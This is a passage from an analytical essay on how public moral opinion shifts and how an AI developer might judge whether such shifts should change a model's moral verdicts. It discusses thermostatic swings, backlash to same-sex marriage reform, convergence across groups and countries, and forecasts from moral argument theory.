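Changes that had begun before 2020 lasted better. In *Pushed and Pulled*, Sides, Tesler and Griffin (2024) report that the share of Americans who agreed that Black people had "gotten less than they deserve" rose from 20 percent in late 2011 to 45 percent in November 2020, and was still 40 percent in March 2024. Four-fifths of that rise remained after more than three years, compared with about a fifth of the excess support for Black Lives Matter that remained after three months. The two questions measure different things, but the contrast suggests that the developer should separate a sudden jump from the slower underlying trend.

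The Breakthrough Institute's *Beyond Thermostatic Response* (2020), an essay from the time of the protests, tried to do this. It argued that Americans really had changed their minds about race but probably not about climate change. Climate concern had risen and fallen with national politics. For example, the share of Democrats who worried a great deal about global warming fell from 58 to 36 percent between 2007 and 2011, a period in which their party won the presidency. But support for racial equality had grown for decades under both parties. The essay drew on the same kind of data as Coggins and colleagues, and acknowledged that the latest surge might fade under a Biden presidency.

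It did fairly well as a forecast about race, since the surge faded and much of the earlier change stayed. But most of the fall in support for Black Lives Matter happened before the 2020 election, so it can't have been a reaction to Biden's policies. Falling news coverage is a better explanation. Sides and colleagues found that cable channels mentioned Floyd, Black Lives Matter and racism much less often after the summer of 2020, apart from a brief spike when a jury convicted Floyd's killer in April 2021.

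The forecast was also hard to get wrong, because it allowed for both a fading surge and a continuing trend. On one measure, the trend hasn't continued. The share of Americans who think the country hasn't gone far enough in giving Black people equal rights was 45 percent in 2019, 49 percent in September 2020 and 43 percent in 2025. In the same 2025 survey, 72 percent of those with an opinion said the attention to race after Floyd's killing had not led to changes that improved Black people's lives. That is evidence against reading the drop as a thermostatic response from people who think the country has now done more.

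### When an issue changes type

Sides and colleagues think race and immigration have become thermostatic issues. White Americans' views on racial inequality hardly changed between 1988 and 2012, under presidents of both parties. Opinion on race and immigration then moved left under Trump and, to varying degrees, back to the right under Biden. Sides and colleagues attribute the change to the parties, which now push harder in opposite directions on both issues.

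Their report came out in July 2024, so later surveys can test it. If they are right, opinion should have moved left again after Trump returned to office in January 2025. Opinion on immigration did so within months. Pew's survey that February was too early to show whether opinion on race did too.

However, different people moved each time. During Trump's first term, Democrats moved left on immigration, apparently because they disliked him and didn't want to agree with him. In 2025, Republicans moved the most, and many of them may have felt that the government was dealing with the problem. Satisfied demand fits the formula *R* = *P*\* − *P*, but dislike of a leader can change what people say their ideals are. A developer can't distinguish these two causes from the national average alone, but a breakdown by party gives a useful clue.

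Opinion on an issue can also follow a long trend and a thermostatic cycle at the same time. Suppose the trend makes opinion 0.35 points more liberal each year, as on racial equality, while the cycle moves it 0.8 points a year away from the president's party, as on the economy. Opinion will then become 1.15 points more liberal each year under a Republican and 0.45 points more conservative each year under a Democrat. Eight years of Democratic government would look like a conservative turn, although the trend hadn't changed. To find the trend, a developer can compare similar points in the cycle, such as the third year of one Democratic presidency with the third year of the next.

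This would still not show whether the trend will continue. Support for same-sex marriage, which once looked like the clearest cultural shift, has fallen since 2022. So an issue's past type is useful evidence about its next shift, but developers should recheck the type whenever the parties change their positions.

### How opinion reacts to reform

Suppose 40 percent of the public supports a reform when it becomes law, and support has been rising by 1 point a year. Barclay and Flores, in *Backlash, Consensus, or Naturalization*, distinguish three models of what happens next:

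- **Consensus:** support keeps rising by 1 point a year, because the law only reflects a change that was already under way.
- **Naturalization:** support rises faster, because the law makes the new practice seem normal and legitimate.
- **Backlash:** support falls, because the law gives opponents something to rally against.

*Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes* (Bishin, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) defines backlash more strictly, as a large and lasting turn of opinion against a policy or group in response to an event that threatens the status quo. A drop in support that lasts only a few months after a court ruling does not meet that definition.

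Many scholars expected same-sex marriage to provoke a backlash, and they seemed to be right when 30 American states added bans to their constitutions between 1992 and early 2014. But legislators and voters can pass a ban by acting on opinions people already held, without anyone becoming more hostile. To detect a backlash in opinion, researchers need to measure opinion before and after the reform.

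Barclay and Flores did this for all 50 states from 1992 to 2015, estimating each state's opinion from national polls and the make-up of its population because few pollsters survey individual states every year. Each year in which a state recognised same-sex marriage was associated with an extra 1.10 points of support, on top of the influence of other states' laws, which would add up to 11 points after ten years. Support was also about 5 points higher after a legislature passed a bill recognising same-sex couples, while rulings by state courts had no clear effect of their own.

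These results favour naturalization, but the states chose their own laws. If support was already accelerating in a state, its legislators had more reason to act, and a rise that would have happened anyway could be attributed to the law. Barclay and Flores also filled in the last two years by extending earlier trends, so some of the figures for the period after the newest laws are projections.

Support for same-sex marriage was 3.25 points lower once a state had a constitutional ban, but it then recovered by 0.27 points a year. At that rate, it would take about 12 years to make up the initial loss. Barclay and Flores call this recovery a backlash against the ban, but concede that it may just reflect the nationwide rise in support.

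Experiments avoid the problem of states choosing their own laws. Bishin and colleagues randomly assigned people to read an invented news story in which a court or the legislature in Oregon extended gay rights, a story about a gay pride parade, or an unrelated story about gun control. The stories about gay rights didn't make readers colder towards gay people or less supportive of same-sex marriage, even in groups likely to object. They also surveyed a new sample just after two real Supreme Court rulings in June 2013 and again found no backlash. But an invented story about Oregon is a mild provocation, and a survey taken within days can't detect resentment that builds slowly.

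Studies that followed the same people over time reached similar conclusions. *The legalization of same-sex marriage in a state is a signal* (Kreitzer, Hamilton and Tolbert, 2014) used interviews with Iowans before and after the state's supreme court legalised same-sex marriage in 2009. The ruling was very unpopular, yet some groups moved towards supporting the policy. *Backlash, Consensus, Legitimacy, or Polarization* (Flores and Barclay) compared people's views before and after the 2013 rulings. Anti-gay attitudes declined most in states that had just introduced same-sex marriage, and the study found little sign of backlash.

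The main evidence of a backlash comes from the 15 states that had not legalised same-sex marriage when the Supreme Court imposed it nationwide in 2015. The McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S* describes a study in which anti-gay bias fell faster in states that passed the reform locally. But in the 15 others, Inverse reports, bias had been falling before the ruling and rose after it. Eric Hehman, one of the researchers, suspected that the rise had since evened out. If so, it was a passing swing and wouldn't meet the stricter definition of backlash.

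These studies all concern one reform in one country, at a time when support for it was already growing, so they don't show that backlashes never happen. They do give developers a reason not to assume that hostile laws or angry headlines mean the public has turned against a reform. They also give developers a reason to look separately at places that adopted a reform and places that had to accept it, because a national average could rise while opinion in a third of the states fell.

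A law can also change what people think others believe without changing their own views. Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, surveyed 1,063 people in five rounds around the 2015 ruling. Afterwards, people thought other Americans supported same-sex marriage more than before, but their own attitudes hadn't changed. Raters who label conduct as "socially acceptable" might therefore change their labels suddenly after a ruling. Developers can check whether moral opinion has changed too by also asking raters what they themselves think is right.

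## Agreement across groups

The national average can move because one party changed its position or because most of the country did. A developer can often tell which by looking at parties, generations, religions or countries separately. Some philosophers go further and argue that if groups that usually disagree all make the same change, it is less likely to be a fashion and more likely to be an improvement. Convergence here means that groups that used to disagree, or that reason separately, move towards the same position.

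The table shows four patterns in the case of the stranger's video. It gives the percentage of each of two equal-sized groups who think posting the video is fine, over three surveys.

| Pattern | Group A | Group B | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups move together | 40, 50, 60 | 30, 40, 50 | 10, 10, 10 |
| One group leads and the other follows | 40, 65, 80 | 30, 40, 70 | 10, 25, 10 |
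| The groups move apart | 40, 50, 60 | 30, 20, 10 | 10, 30, 50 |
| One group reverses | 40, 60, 60 | 30, 50, 35 | 10, 10, 25 |

When the groups move apart, the overall average is 35 percent in all three surveys, so a developer who tracked only the average would miss a large change. The gap between the groups can also mislead, because by the second survey it has grown in both cases, to 25 points where one group leads and to 30 where the groups move apart. Group B's direction is the useful clue at that stage, because a slow group moving the same way may still catch up.

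### When agreement counts as evidence

Agreement between groups is evidence only to the extent that they judged independently, as with the voters in Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose a new view is equally likely beforehand to be an improvement or not, and a group adopts it 60 percent of the time if it is and 40 percent of the time if it isn't. If one group adopts the view, the probability that it is an improvement rises from 50 to 60 percent. If five groups adopt it independently, the odds are (0.6/0.4)⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, which is a probability of 88 percent.

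If the other four groups copied the first, the probability that the view is an improvement stays at 60 percent. If each of the four instead has an even chance of copying the first group and otherwise judges for itself, each adopts the view with probability 0.8 if it is an improvement and 0.7 if it isn't. The odds are then (0.6 × 0.8⁴)/(0.4 × 0.7⁴), or about 2.6 to 1, which is a probability of 72 percent. Agreement among these five groups is therefore only slightly stronger evidence than agreement between two groups that judge independently.

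Even groups that don't copy each other may not be independent. They may have watched the same news, grown richer at the same time or asked the same chatbot. If they all profit from a cruel practice, their agreement about it is no evidence for the view they share, or is even evidence against it. A group's agreement is the strongest evidence when it goes against the group's own leaders, interests or traditions.

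### Different speeds or different directions

Baldassarri and Park, in *Was There a Culture War?*, tested the common belief that American Democrats and Republicans have moved apart on moral questions. They took every issue that appeared in the American National Election Study at least three times between 1972 and 2016 and added moral questions from the General Social Survey, for a total of 78 issues, including 37 moral ones such as divorce, gay rights and marijuana. They calculated the share of each party's supporters who gave the liberal answer and fitted a trend for each issue and party. Their model pulled the estimates for issues with little data towards the average for similar issues.

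On economic issues and civil rights, Democrats and Republicans moved in opposite directions. In both 1972 and 2016, about 32 percent of the public thought the government should guarantee everyone a job and a good standard of living. But between 1972 and 2012, support rose from 39 to 47 percent among Democrats and fell from 20 to 13 percent among Republicans.

On most moral issues, both parties became more liberal, and Democrats did so sooner. In the late 1980s, for example, about half of each party supported laws against job discrimination towards gay people. In the 1990s support rose among Democrats but not Republicans, so someone who studied only that decade would have seen the country dividing. Republicans then began to catch up, and by 2012 the gap had almost closed, with four-fifths of the public in favour.

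A little arithmetic shows how large this illusion can be. New views often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Suppose support in the leading party is

*p*(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−0.15*t*))

where *t* is the number of years since half the party agreed, and the other party follows the same curve ten years later. At one point, support is 5 percent in the leading party and 1 percent in the other. After 25 years, it is 68 and 32 percent, and after another 25, it is 99 and 95 percent. The gap grows from 4 points to 36 and then shrinks back to 4, although neither party ever moved away from the other's final position.

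The S shape also bears on whether people changed their minds independently. Baldassarri and Park cite the economist Peyton Young's result that when people take up a new idea independently, support rises fastest at the start. If a tenth of the holdouts convert each year for their own reasons, the first year brings 10 converts per hundred people, the second 9 and the third about 8. Mixing quick and slow groups doesn't change this, because the quick converts run out first. A slow start followed by acceleration therefore suggests that people influenced one another, or that something else, such as a growing campaign, made conversion easier over time. Baldassarri and Park couldn't observe who influenced whom. But if influence did drive these changes, agreement between the parties is weaker evidence than two independent judgments would be.

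Other evidence partly restores the value of agreement across groups. Republican voters became more liberal on gay rights while Republican leaders were becoming more conservative, so the voters weren't just following their party. Baldassarri and Park suspect that many changed their minds when a relative or close friend came out, which happened about as often in Republican families as in Democratic ones. A father who changes his mind because his daughter came out has learned something he couldn't have learned from his party.

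Abortion is the main exception. Support for legal abortion grew in both parties during the 1970s, but in the late 1980s Republicans turned against it while support kept growing among Democrats. A shared trend can therefore end once the parties take opposing positions. Baldassarri and Park's data on same-sex marriage ended in 2016 and covered only the first part of the curve, so they couldn't know whether Republicans would catch up or turn back.

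### Same-sex marriage since 2022

At first, Republicans did catch up. When Gallup first asked Americans in 1996 whether the law should recognise same-sex marriages as valid, 27 percent agreed. The later percentages in the table come from Gallup's *Record Party Divide 10 Years After Same-Sex Marriage Ruling* (2025) and *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026), except the 2004 party figures, which come from Lotz's *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks* (2026).

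| | 2004 | 2022 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 42 | 71 | 68 | 65 |
| Democrats | 54 | 87 | 88 | 87 |
| Independents | 48 | 73 | 76 | 67 |
| Republicans | 22 | 55 | 41 | 37 |

The national drop of 6 points is only slightly larger than the gap of about 5 points that chance alone could produce between two such polls. The 2026 poll reached 1,001 people and had a margin of error of 4 points, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attitudes toward same-sex marriage and transgender issues are shifting, Gallup poll shows*. However, PRRI's *Mapping Support for LGBTQ Rights Across the 50 States* (2026) also reports a decline, based on a much larger survey. Support fell from 69 percent in 2022 to 65 percent in 2025, when PRRI conducted more than 22,000 interviews.

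The surveys disagree more about Republicans. PRRI, which asks about "allowing same-sex couples to marry legally", found 49 percent of them in favour in 2025, 8 points more than Gallup found that year. In PRRI's data, Republican support was still 15 points higher than in 2015, while Gallup's 2026 figure is back at its 2015 level. The estimated size of the decline in Republican support therefore depends on which survey is used and how it asks the question.

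Some of that turn could also come from people changing party instead of changing their minds, since support among Republicans falls when supporters of same-sex marriage leave the party. But for this alone to explain the drop from 55 to 37 percent, more than half of the party's supporters of same-sex marriage would have had to leave, which is hard to believe. Switching parties also can't lower the national average.

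There are at least three ways to read the decline.

| Reading | What would be happening | Later data that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan swing | Republicans are responding to their party's leaders and media | Republican support recovers when leaders drop the subject, and other groups hold steady |
| Start of a reversal | People of all parties are beginning to change their minds | Support keeps falling among independents, then among Democrats and each new cohort of adults |
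| Pause | The people who were easiest to persuade have already changed their minds | Support stays near its present level for some years and then rises again among independents and Republicans |

A partisan swing would explain why Democrats haven't moved. Lotz quotes Gallup's Jeffrey Jones, who thinks the 2024 election campaign could have contributed, but the campaign can't have started the decline because Republican support had already fallen below half in 2023. A thermostatic response doesn't fit well, because it should have pushed opinion in a liberal direction after Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, but support has fallen since then. If the parties have now taken sides permanently, as they did on abortion, Republicans may never swing back.

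The best evidence of a wider reversal comes from independents. Their support fell by 9 points between 2025 and 2026, although chance alone could produce a drop almost that large in a group of a few hundred people. On a related question, PRRI's *Support for LGBTQ Rights in 2026* (2026) reports that support for laws against discrimination fell between 2022 and 2026 from 82 to 69 percent among independents and from 66 to 52 percent among Republicans.

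The gap between young and old in support for same-sex marriage has also shrunk, from 30 points in 2015 to 6 in 2025. PRRI found that support fell from 71 to 67 percent among adults under 30, mainly because of a drop among young independents, and rose from 41 to 61 percent among those aged 65 and over. If newcomers replace 15 percent of adults in a decade, a 30-point gap adds 4.5 points to national support, but a 6-point gap adds less than 1, so cohort replacement will no longer do much to reverse a decline.

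Some opponents of same-sex marriage think the public has learned from experience. Christian Today's *Poll shows drop in support for same-sex marriage in the US* quotes Tony Perkins of the Family Research Council, a conservative Christian group. He argues that supporters promised nothing else would change, and that people have since seen commercial surrogacy grow and institutions press them to affirm new identities. If people were drawing this lesson regardless of party, some Democrats should have drawn it too, but there is little sign of that so far.

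The rise in support may have paused because support was already so high. With nearly nine in ten Democrats in favour, any further rise has to come from groups that were always harder to persuade. Baldassarri and Park also allow for a trend that stops before the gap closes, because some people will never adopt the new view. For now, the evidence suggests that the turn is mainly partisan. Another large fall in support among independents in 2027 would be a good reason to reconsider.

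Polls that word the question differently show lower support. ABC News' *How US adults' views on same-sex marriage have changed* (2025) gives 63 percent support in the General Social Survey, and Christian Today reports 54 percent in an Economist/YouGov poll from July 2026. But the YouGov poll let people answer "not sure", and 13 percent did. Opposition was 32 percent, the same as in Gallup's latest poll. Support in YouGov's polls had ranged from 51 to 55 percent since December 2025, with no clear trend. The 11-point gap between Gallup and YouGov is therefore mostly due to differences between the questionnaires rather than a drop in support.

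### Growing apart in the same direction

Parties in one country share its news, schools and laws. Countries are more separate, so agreement among them would be stronger evidence, but they have grown further apart on many moral questions. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed World Values Survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. For each of 40 questions, they calculated every country's average answer on a scale from 0 to 1, then the standard deviation of those averages, which measures how widely the countries differ. Differences grew on 27 of the 40 questions, most of all on those about tolerance and obedience. The standard deviation for whether homosexuality is justifiable rose by 141 percent.

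On the questions where answers diverged most, people in Europe, Oceania and the Americas became more liberal, while averages in Asia and Africa stayed about the same. Some countries moved in opposite directions. The share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39 to 18 percent, while in Pakistan it rose from 32 to 49 percent. Neighbouring countries became more alike, perhaps because they influence each other or face similar conditions. Agreement among countries in one region is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of unrelated countries.

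*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) reports more agreement on manners. The researchers asked people how appropriate various behaviours were in various places, such as singing on a bus or crying at work, and compared the answers with those from a similar survey in 2000–2003. The main comparison covers 12 kinds of behaviour in 10 situations and 22 societies. People had become more accepting of crying in all 22 societies, and of listening to music on headphones in 21. In most societies, they had become stricter about arguing and flirting.

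The change was smaller than the title suggests. Overall, ratings became more permissive by 0.03 points on a six-point scale, and people became less tolerant of conduct they saw as inconsiderate or vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues had expected more tolerance of vulgarity, and they suggest that people may now care more about offending others. The samples were young and not random, and two surveys twenty years apart can't show whether the changes were steady.

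The researchers describe the pattern of change as highly consistent across societies, with a score of 0.94 out of 1 on a standard measure (Cronbach's alpha). But this score rises with the number of societies, and with 22 societies, 0.94 corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.4 between the changes in any two. That is still real agreement, and some of the same researchers have found similar patterns of change on moral issues in 94 societies. A common cause, such as the spread of headphones nearly everywhere, could explain part of the agreement.

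Moral opinion in different countries can move in the same direction while the gap between them widens. Between 2000 and 2020, income per person rose from about $25,000 to $50,000 in both Canada and Hong Kong. On Jackson and Medvedev's scale, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap grew from 0.20 to 0.30. Similarly, the review *Cultures and Persons* reports that values emphasising personal freedom rose in almost all the countries sampled, but fastest in those with knowledge economies.

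This divergence could be the early part of a worldwide S-curve, with rich Western countries changing first. Jackson and Medvedev found that the divergence slowed in the later surveys, which would fit that explanation but would also fit regions settling permanently on different values. They also found that richer European countries had more distinctive values but found no such link in Asia or Africa, so rising incomes may not lead the rest of the world to adopt Western values.

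When opinion in different groups moves in the same direction, that is some evidence that the change has a common reason behind it, or at least a common cause. How far apart the groups' opinions are determines whether a developer can use a single verdict to represent users in both Toronto and Hong Kong.

### From convergence to moral truth

Huemer's case for moral realism draws the largest conclusion from convergence. Premise by premise, it runs roughly as follows:

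1. Over several centuries, societies around the world have moved towards liberal values.
2. The changes fit together across many issues, and societies with different traditions have made them.
3. Biological evolution is too slow to explain this. Culture can explain why people keep the values they grew up with, but not why so many cultures changed theirs in the same direction.
4. The best explanation is that liberal values are correct and that people have gradually come to see this.
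5. Therefore, there are moral truths, and liberal values come close to them.

In Huemer's account, a few reformers see past the prejudices of their time, other people gradually come to agree with them, and the next reformers start from those shared views.

Hopster thinks the historical record fits this account less well than Huemer suggests, which is a reason to doubt the first premise. The divergence that Jackson and Medvedev found is another. Huemer can reply that forty years is a short time, and that the largest changes, such as the abolition of slavery, are now law everywhere. He can also reply that his argument only requires countries to move in the same direction, not at the same speed. This last reply is fair for countries like Hong Kong, but not for those that have moved the other way.

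The second premise depends on societies changing their morals independently, which they have rarely done. They have traded, fought, preached to and ruled one another. Japanese women gained the vote in 1945, under American occupation, after Japanese campaigners had demanded it for decades. That was probably partly a separate discovery and partly a copy. Hopster points to socialisation and the spread of similar technologies and economies, both of which would make societies' values more alike whether or not those values were true.

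Cofnas (2020), in *A Debunking Explanation for Moral Progress*, attacks the third premise by offering causes that Huemer's list leaves out. Many people gain from liberal values, so they have selfish reasons to support them. As societies grow richer, they become better at suppressing violence, and people who live in safety find it easier to sympathise with strangers. Cofnas argues that neither process tracks moral truth, since each would push societies towards liberalism even if there were no such truth.

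A realist can accept these causes but dispute what they show. Safety might help people judge better, in which case the same history would explain how they discovered the truth. Self-interest doesn't always mislead either. Enslaved people wanted freedom for themselves, and they were right to think they should have it. But this reply assumes that sympathy improves moral judgment, and someone who doubts liberal values may doubt that too.

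Hopster objects to the fourth premise, arguing that history has many causes, so an explanation that combines several fits it better than one that relies on a single discovery. Besides socialisation and economic change, he mentions lessons from past disasters, people's efforts to make their views consistent, and the need for rules that let distant societies cooperate. Huemer's explanation is simpler, but that is only a weak reason to prefer it if the other causes were operating anyway.

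A developer can use this debate without settling whether moral truths exist. On almost any view of ethics, some of Hopster's causes, such as learning from disasters and removing inconsistencies, are good reasons to change one's mind, but conformity is not. If societies converged mainly because people copied powerful neighbours, their agreement gives an AI little reason to adopt the new verdict.

### Does each group get a veto?

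If a developer updates a verdict only when most people in every group accept the new view, any group can block a change, even a group that profits from the old practice. In the United States before the Civil War, this rule would have let slaveholders prevent an AI from condemning slavery.

The rule also becomes stricter with each group the developer adds. If each group has an 80 percent chance of accepting a sound change, and the groups decide independently, the chance that they all accept it is 51 percent with three groups and 11 percent with ten. The result depends heavily on how the developer divides the public. PRRI found majority support for same-sex marriage in 48 of the 50 states in 2025, but only 37 percent support among white evangelical Protestants and 19 percent among Jehovah's Witnesses.

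The rule is unclear about what to do when agreement breaks down. In Gallup's figures, most Democrats, independents and Republicans supported same-sex marriage in 2021 and 2022, but Republican support then fell below half. If the new verdict needed majority support in all three groups to be adopted, it has lost that support. But the old verdict doesn't have it either, and keeping the old verdict because it came first would favour it for no moral reason.

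The best reply is to treat agreement as evidence rather than a requirement. A group's refusal then counts against a change only to the extent that the group is less likely to refuse a sound change than a bad one. Suppose slaveholders would reject abolition 95 percent of the time if it were right and 99 percent if it were wrong. Starting from even odds, their refusal lowers the probability that abolition is right only to 49 percent. If a group with nothing to gain would reject a sound change 20 percent of the time and a bad one 60 percent, its refusal lowers the probability from even odds to 25 percent, which is a good reason to wait.

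This makes it easy for developers to cheat by calling any group they disagree with biased. They can guard against it by deciding what counts as a conflict of interest before they see the results, and by applying the same test to the groups that favour the change. A group with an interest in the outcome can still have something to contribute. The strangers in the videos have a personal reason to object, but they are also the ones who know what it is like to appear in one.

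## Quality of argument

Groups can come to agree because they copied one another or because one side had better reasons. If the reasons were better, the change is probably more likely to last and to be an improvement. But "better" can mean several things. An argument may be of a kind that tends to persuade people. It may still persuade them after they have heard the other side and checked the facts. Or it may be sound, with true premises and a conclusion that follows from them. "Everybody films everything now" might persuade a teenager who wants to post a stranger's video, but it probably wouldn't after an hour's discussion. And educated people can still accept a conclusion after long discussion even though it rests on a false premise, as happened with many defences of slavery.

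### Arguments that win people over

Kimmo Eriksson and Pontus Strimling, two researchers in Sweden, proposed moral argument theory in 2015. It predicts which opinions will gain support from the kinds of argument people can offer for them. Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, list four assumptions:

1. In daily life, people hear arguments for different opinions, from one another and from the media.
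2. Liberals and conservatives both accept arguments about harm, fairness and liberty. Only conservatives give much weight to arguments about loyalty, authority and purity.
3. People agree on which kinds of argument can support which opinion, so one side of an issue usually has more of the widely accepted kinds.
4. People are more likely to change their minds when they hear a kind of argument that matters to them.

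The categories come from moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into a few basic types. Psychologists call harm, fairness and liberty "individualizing" because they concern what happens to individuals, and loyalty, authority and purity "binding" because they concern a community's structure and ideals. A side's argument advantage is its lead in individualizing arguments. If the four assumptions hold, people will switch towards the side with this advantage more often than away from it.

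*How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2022) describes how to measure argument advantage. Participants answer a moral question yes or no and then see a list with one argument of each kind, such as "someone is cruel" or "someone's freedom of choice is restricted". They tick the arguments that support their answer, then those that someone who gave the opposite answer would choose. Only four kinds count towards the score: harm, violence (listed separately from harm), fairness and liberty. The argument advantage is the share of these four ticked for one side minus the share ticked for the other.

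In the example of the stranger's video, a participant might tick harm and fairness for "posting it is wrong" and liberty for "posting it is fine". The advantage of "wrong" is then 2/4 − 1/4, or 0.25. The researchers average the scores of about 100 participants. The average could lie between −1 and 1, but on 27 questions from a long-running American election survey it ranged only from −0.24 to 0.28.

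The score would be of little use if each side saw arguments only for its own position. Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions*, using 98 questions in the United States and a measure of agreement on which 1 means identical ratings. Liberals and conservatives scored 0.93, close to the 0.94 or so expected from two random halves of the same sample. People who disagreed about the issue itself scored 0.82 in the United States, against 0.85 for random halves, and 0.53 in Brazil, against 0.72. So opponents mostly recognise each other's reasons in the United States, but less so in Brazil.

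### From arguments to a forecast

*Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple mathematical model of how an opinion with an argument advantage spreads. A share *q* of the population is liberal and the rest is conservative. At each step, everyone has a probability *d* of hearing an argument from a randomly chosen person. A conservative who hears an argument for the opinion they don't hold switches with probability *s*, whether or not that opinion has the advantage. A liberal switches with probability *s* if the opinion has the advantage and (1 − *a*)*s* if it doesn't, where *a* is the size of the advantage.

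Suppose there are 1,000 liberals and 1,000 conservatives, each group is evenly split, *d* times *s* is 0.1 and *a* is 0.4. In the first step, 25 conservatives switch in each direction. Among liberals, 25 switch to the favoured opinion and 15 switch away, a net gain of 10. At the next step, conservatives hear slightly more arguments for the favoured opinion than against it, so they begin to drift the same way, even though binding arguments move them just as easily as individualizing ones.

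Let *l* be the share of liberals who hold the favoured opinion and *p* the share of the whole population. When the changes in the two groups are added up, most of the terms cancel, and the gain in each step is

Δ*p* = *dsaq* · *l*(1 − *p*)

This is never negative, so in the model the favoured opinion always gains ground overall, and gains faster if the advantage is larger or there are more liberals. As long as the two groups hold similar views, *l* is close to *p*, and the gain is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). That produces the S-shaped curve that Baldassarri and Park saw in American opinion on gay rights.

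An S-curve becomes a straight line if support is measured in logits, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Strimling and colleagues therefore forecast opinion by adding the same amount, the drift *c*, for every year:

logit(*y* after τ years) = logit(*y* now) + *c*τ, where *c* = α + β·AA

Here *y* is the share of people who hold an opinion, and AA is that opinion's argument advantage. The researchers estimated α as 0.00 and β as 0.24 from American trends up to 2018.

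For the stranger's video, an advantage of 0.25 means that support for "posting it is wrong" rises by 0.06 logits a year. If 44 percent hold this view today (−0.24 in logits), ten years of drift would bring it to 0.36, or 59 percent. The theory therefore predicts that disapproval will recover, and it suggests that something other than arguments caused the fall from 70 to 44 percent. A developer who trusted the theory would hesitate to change the verdict. But the forecast for two years ahead is only 47 percent, which a survey of 1,000 people could hardly distinguish from no change.

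The formula also gives a rough limit on how fast arguments of this kind can shift opinion. Even with an advantage of 0.28, support for an opinion would take ten years to rise from 50 to 66 percent. When opinion moves much faster than that, these arguments can't be the main cause.

### How well the forecasts have done

Strimling and colleagues first tested the method on past data by forecasting the 2018 answers to 63 moral questions in the General Social Survey from several earlier dates. They then forecast 102 opinions before seeing the next survey, which came out in 2021 and repeated 60 of the questions. The table gives the average squared error, in squared percentage points, for their method and two simpler ones.

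| Forecast | Argument advantage | Past trend continues | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2010 to 2018 | 19.9 | 27.8 | 44.9 |
| From 2012 to 2018 | 25.1 | 27.8 | 44.7 |
| From 2014 to 2018 | 15.5 | 18.3 | 22.9 |
| From 2016 to 2018 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 8.6 |
| To 2021, all 60 questions | 29.7 | 29.7 | 32.7 |
| To 2021, without 14 questions linked to events | 15.7 | 18.3 | 21.3 |

Over eight years, the method was typically off by about 4.5 points, compared with 6.7 for assuming no change. However, participants rated the arguments years after 2010, by which time much of the change had already happened. If a side's arguments become more familiar as it gains support, the ratings may partly reflect the trend they were supposed to predict.

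The 2021 forecast avoids that problem, but it was much less successful. Its squared error was 29.7 instead of 32.7, which means a typical miss of 5.4 points instead of 5.7, and continuing past trends did equally well. The method got the direction right for 68 percent of the questions, compared with 60 percent for continuing past trends and 50 percent for guessing. The 60 questions cover only 21 subjects, so they amount to fewer than 60 independent tests.

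The pandemic made a fair test difficult. The survey moved from face-to-face interviews to the web, and its response rate fell from 60 to 17 percent. The protests of 2020 and the attack on the Capitol in January 2021 complicated the test further. The forecast did worst on whether people who advocate a military takeover should be free to speak, where its squared error was 160.8, compared with 128.2 for assuming no change. Without the 14 questions that such events might have affected, the method got the direction right 76 percent of the time and explained 39 percent of the variation in how far opinions moved, compared with 13 percent when those questions were included.

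The researchers acknowledge that they chose those 14 questions after seeing the results. A developer can't choose questions this way, because nobody knows in advance which subjects the events of the next few years will affect. Those subjects are also the most likely to produce a swing, so the method is least reliable on the questions where the developer most needs it.

The widest test is the 2025 study, which estimated how opinion on 33 moral issues had changed in 94 societies. The researchers measured argument advantage by surveying 965 people in the United States and Greece, and ratings from the two countries were nearly identical. They registered two main tests in advance. In the first, which covered ten issues from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, the correlation between argument advantage and the speed of change was 0.87. In the second, which covered 15 issues from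 another international survey, it was 0.54, with a margin of error that reached almost to zero. With all 33 issues and all the available data, the correlation was 0.63. Opinion also changed faster in societies that rely more on individualizing arguments, as the model predicts.

The theory's prediction failed most clearly on whether legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens. Equal rights had an argument advantage of 0.47, the second largest in the study, yet support fell at a rate that would take it from 50 to 44 percent in ten years. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the number of migrants grew and that people worried about economic consequences that the list of moral arguments doesn't include. The theory assumes a fixed world in which only arguments circulate, but opinion on immigration reacts strongly to events and governments.

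The predictions also failed on other issues. Individualizing arguments count strongly against parents beating their children, with a score of −0.28, but acceptance of it rose slightly in the 35 societies with data. Acceptance of keeping money one has found rose quickly, although neither side had an advantage. The view that convicting an innocent person is a worse mistake than freeing a guilty one became slightly less common, despite an advantage of 0.31.

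### Checks against later surveys

The American forecasts run to 2030, so newer surveys can test them. The researchers expected their method to be more accurate than simple trends from 2022 onwards.

Same-sex relations are a natural place to look, because acceptance of homosexuality has the largest advantage in the 2025 study. In the raw counts from the General Social Survey's *homosex* table, the share answering "not wrong at all" rose from 42 percent in 2010 to 57 percent in 2018. If this opinion has an advantage of 0.28, the formula gives 61 percent in 2021, 63 percent in 2022 and 74 percent in 2030. The forecast did well through 2022. The counts give 62 percent for 2021 and 61 percent for 2022, and an analysis by the political scientist Ryan Burge, which Baptist News Global describes, gives 63 percent for 2022.

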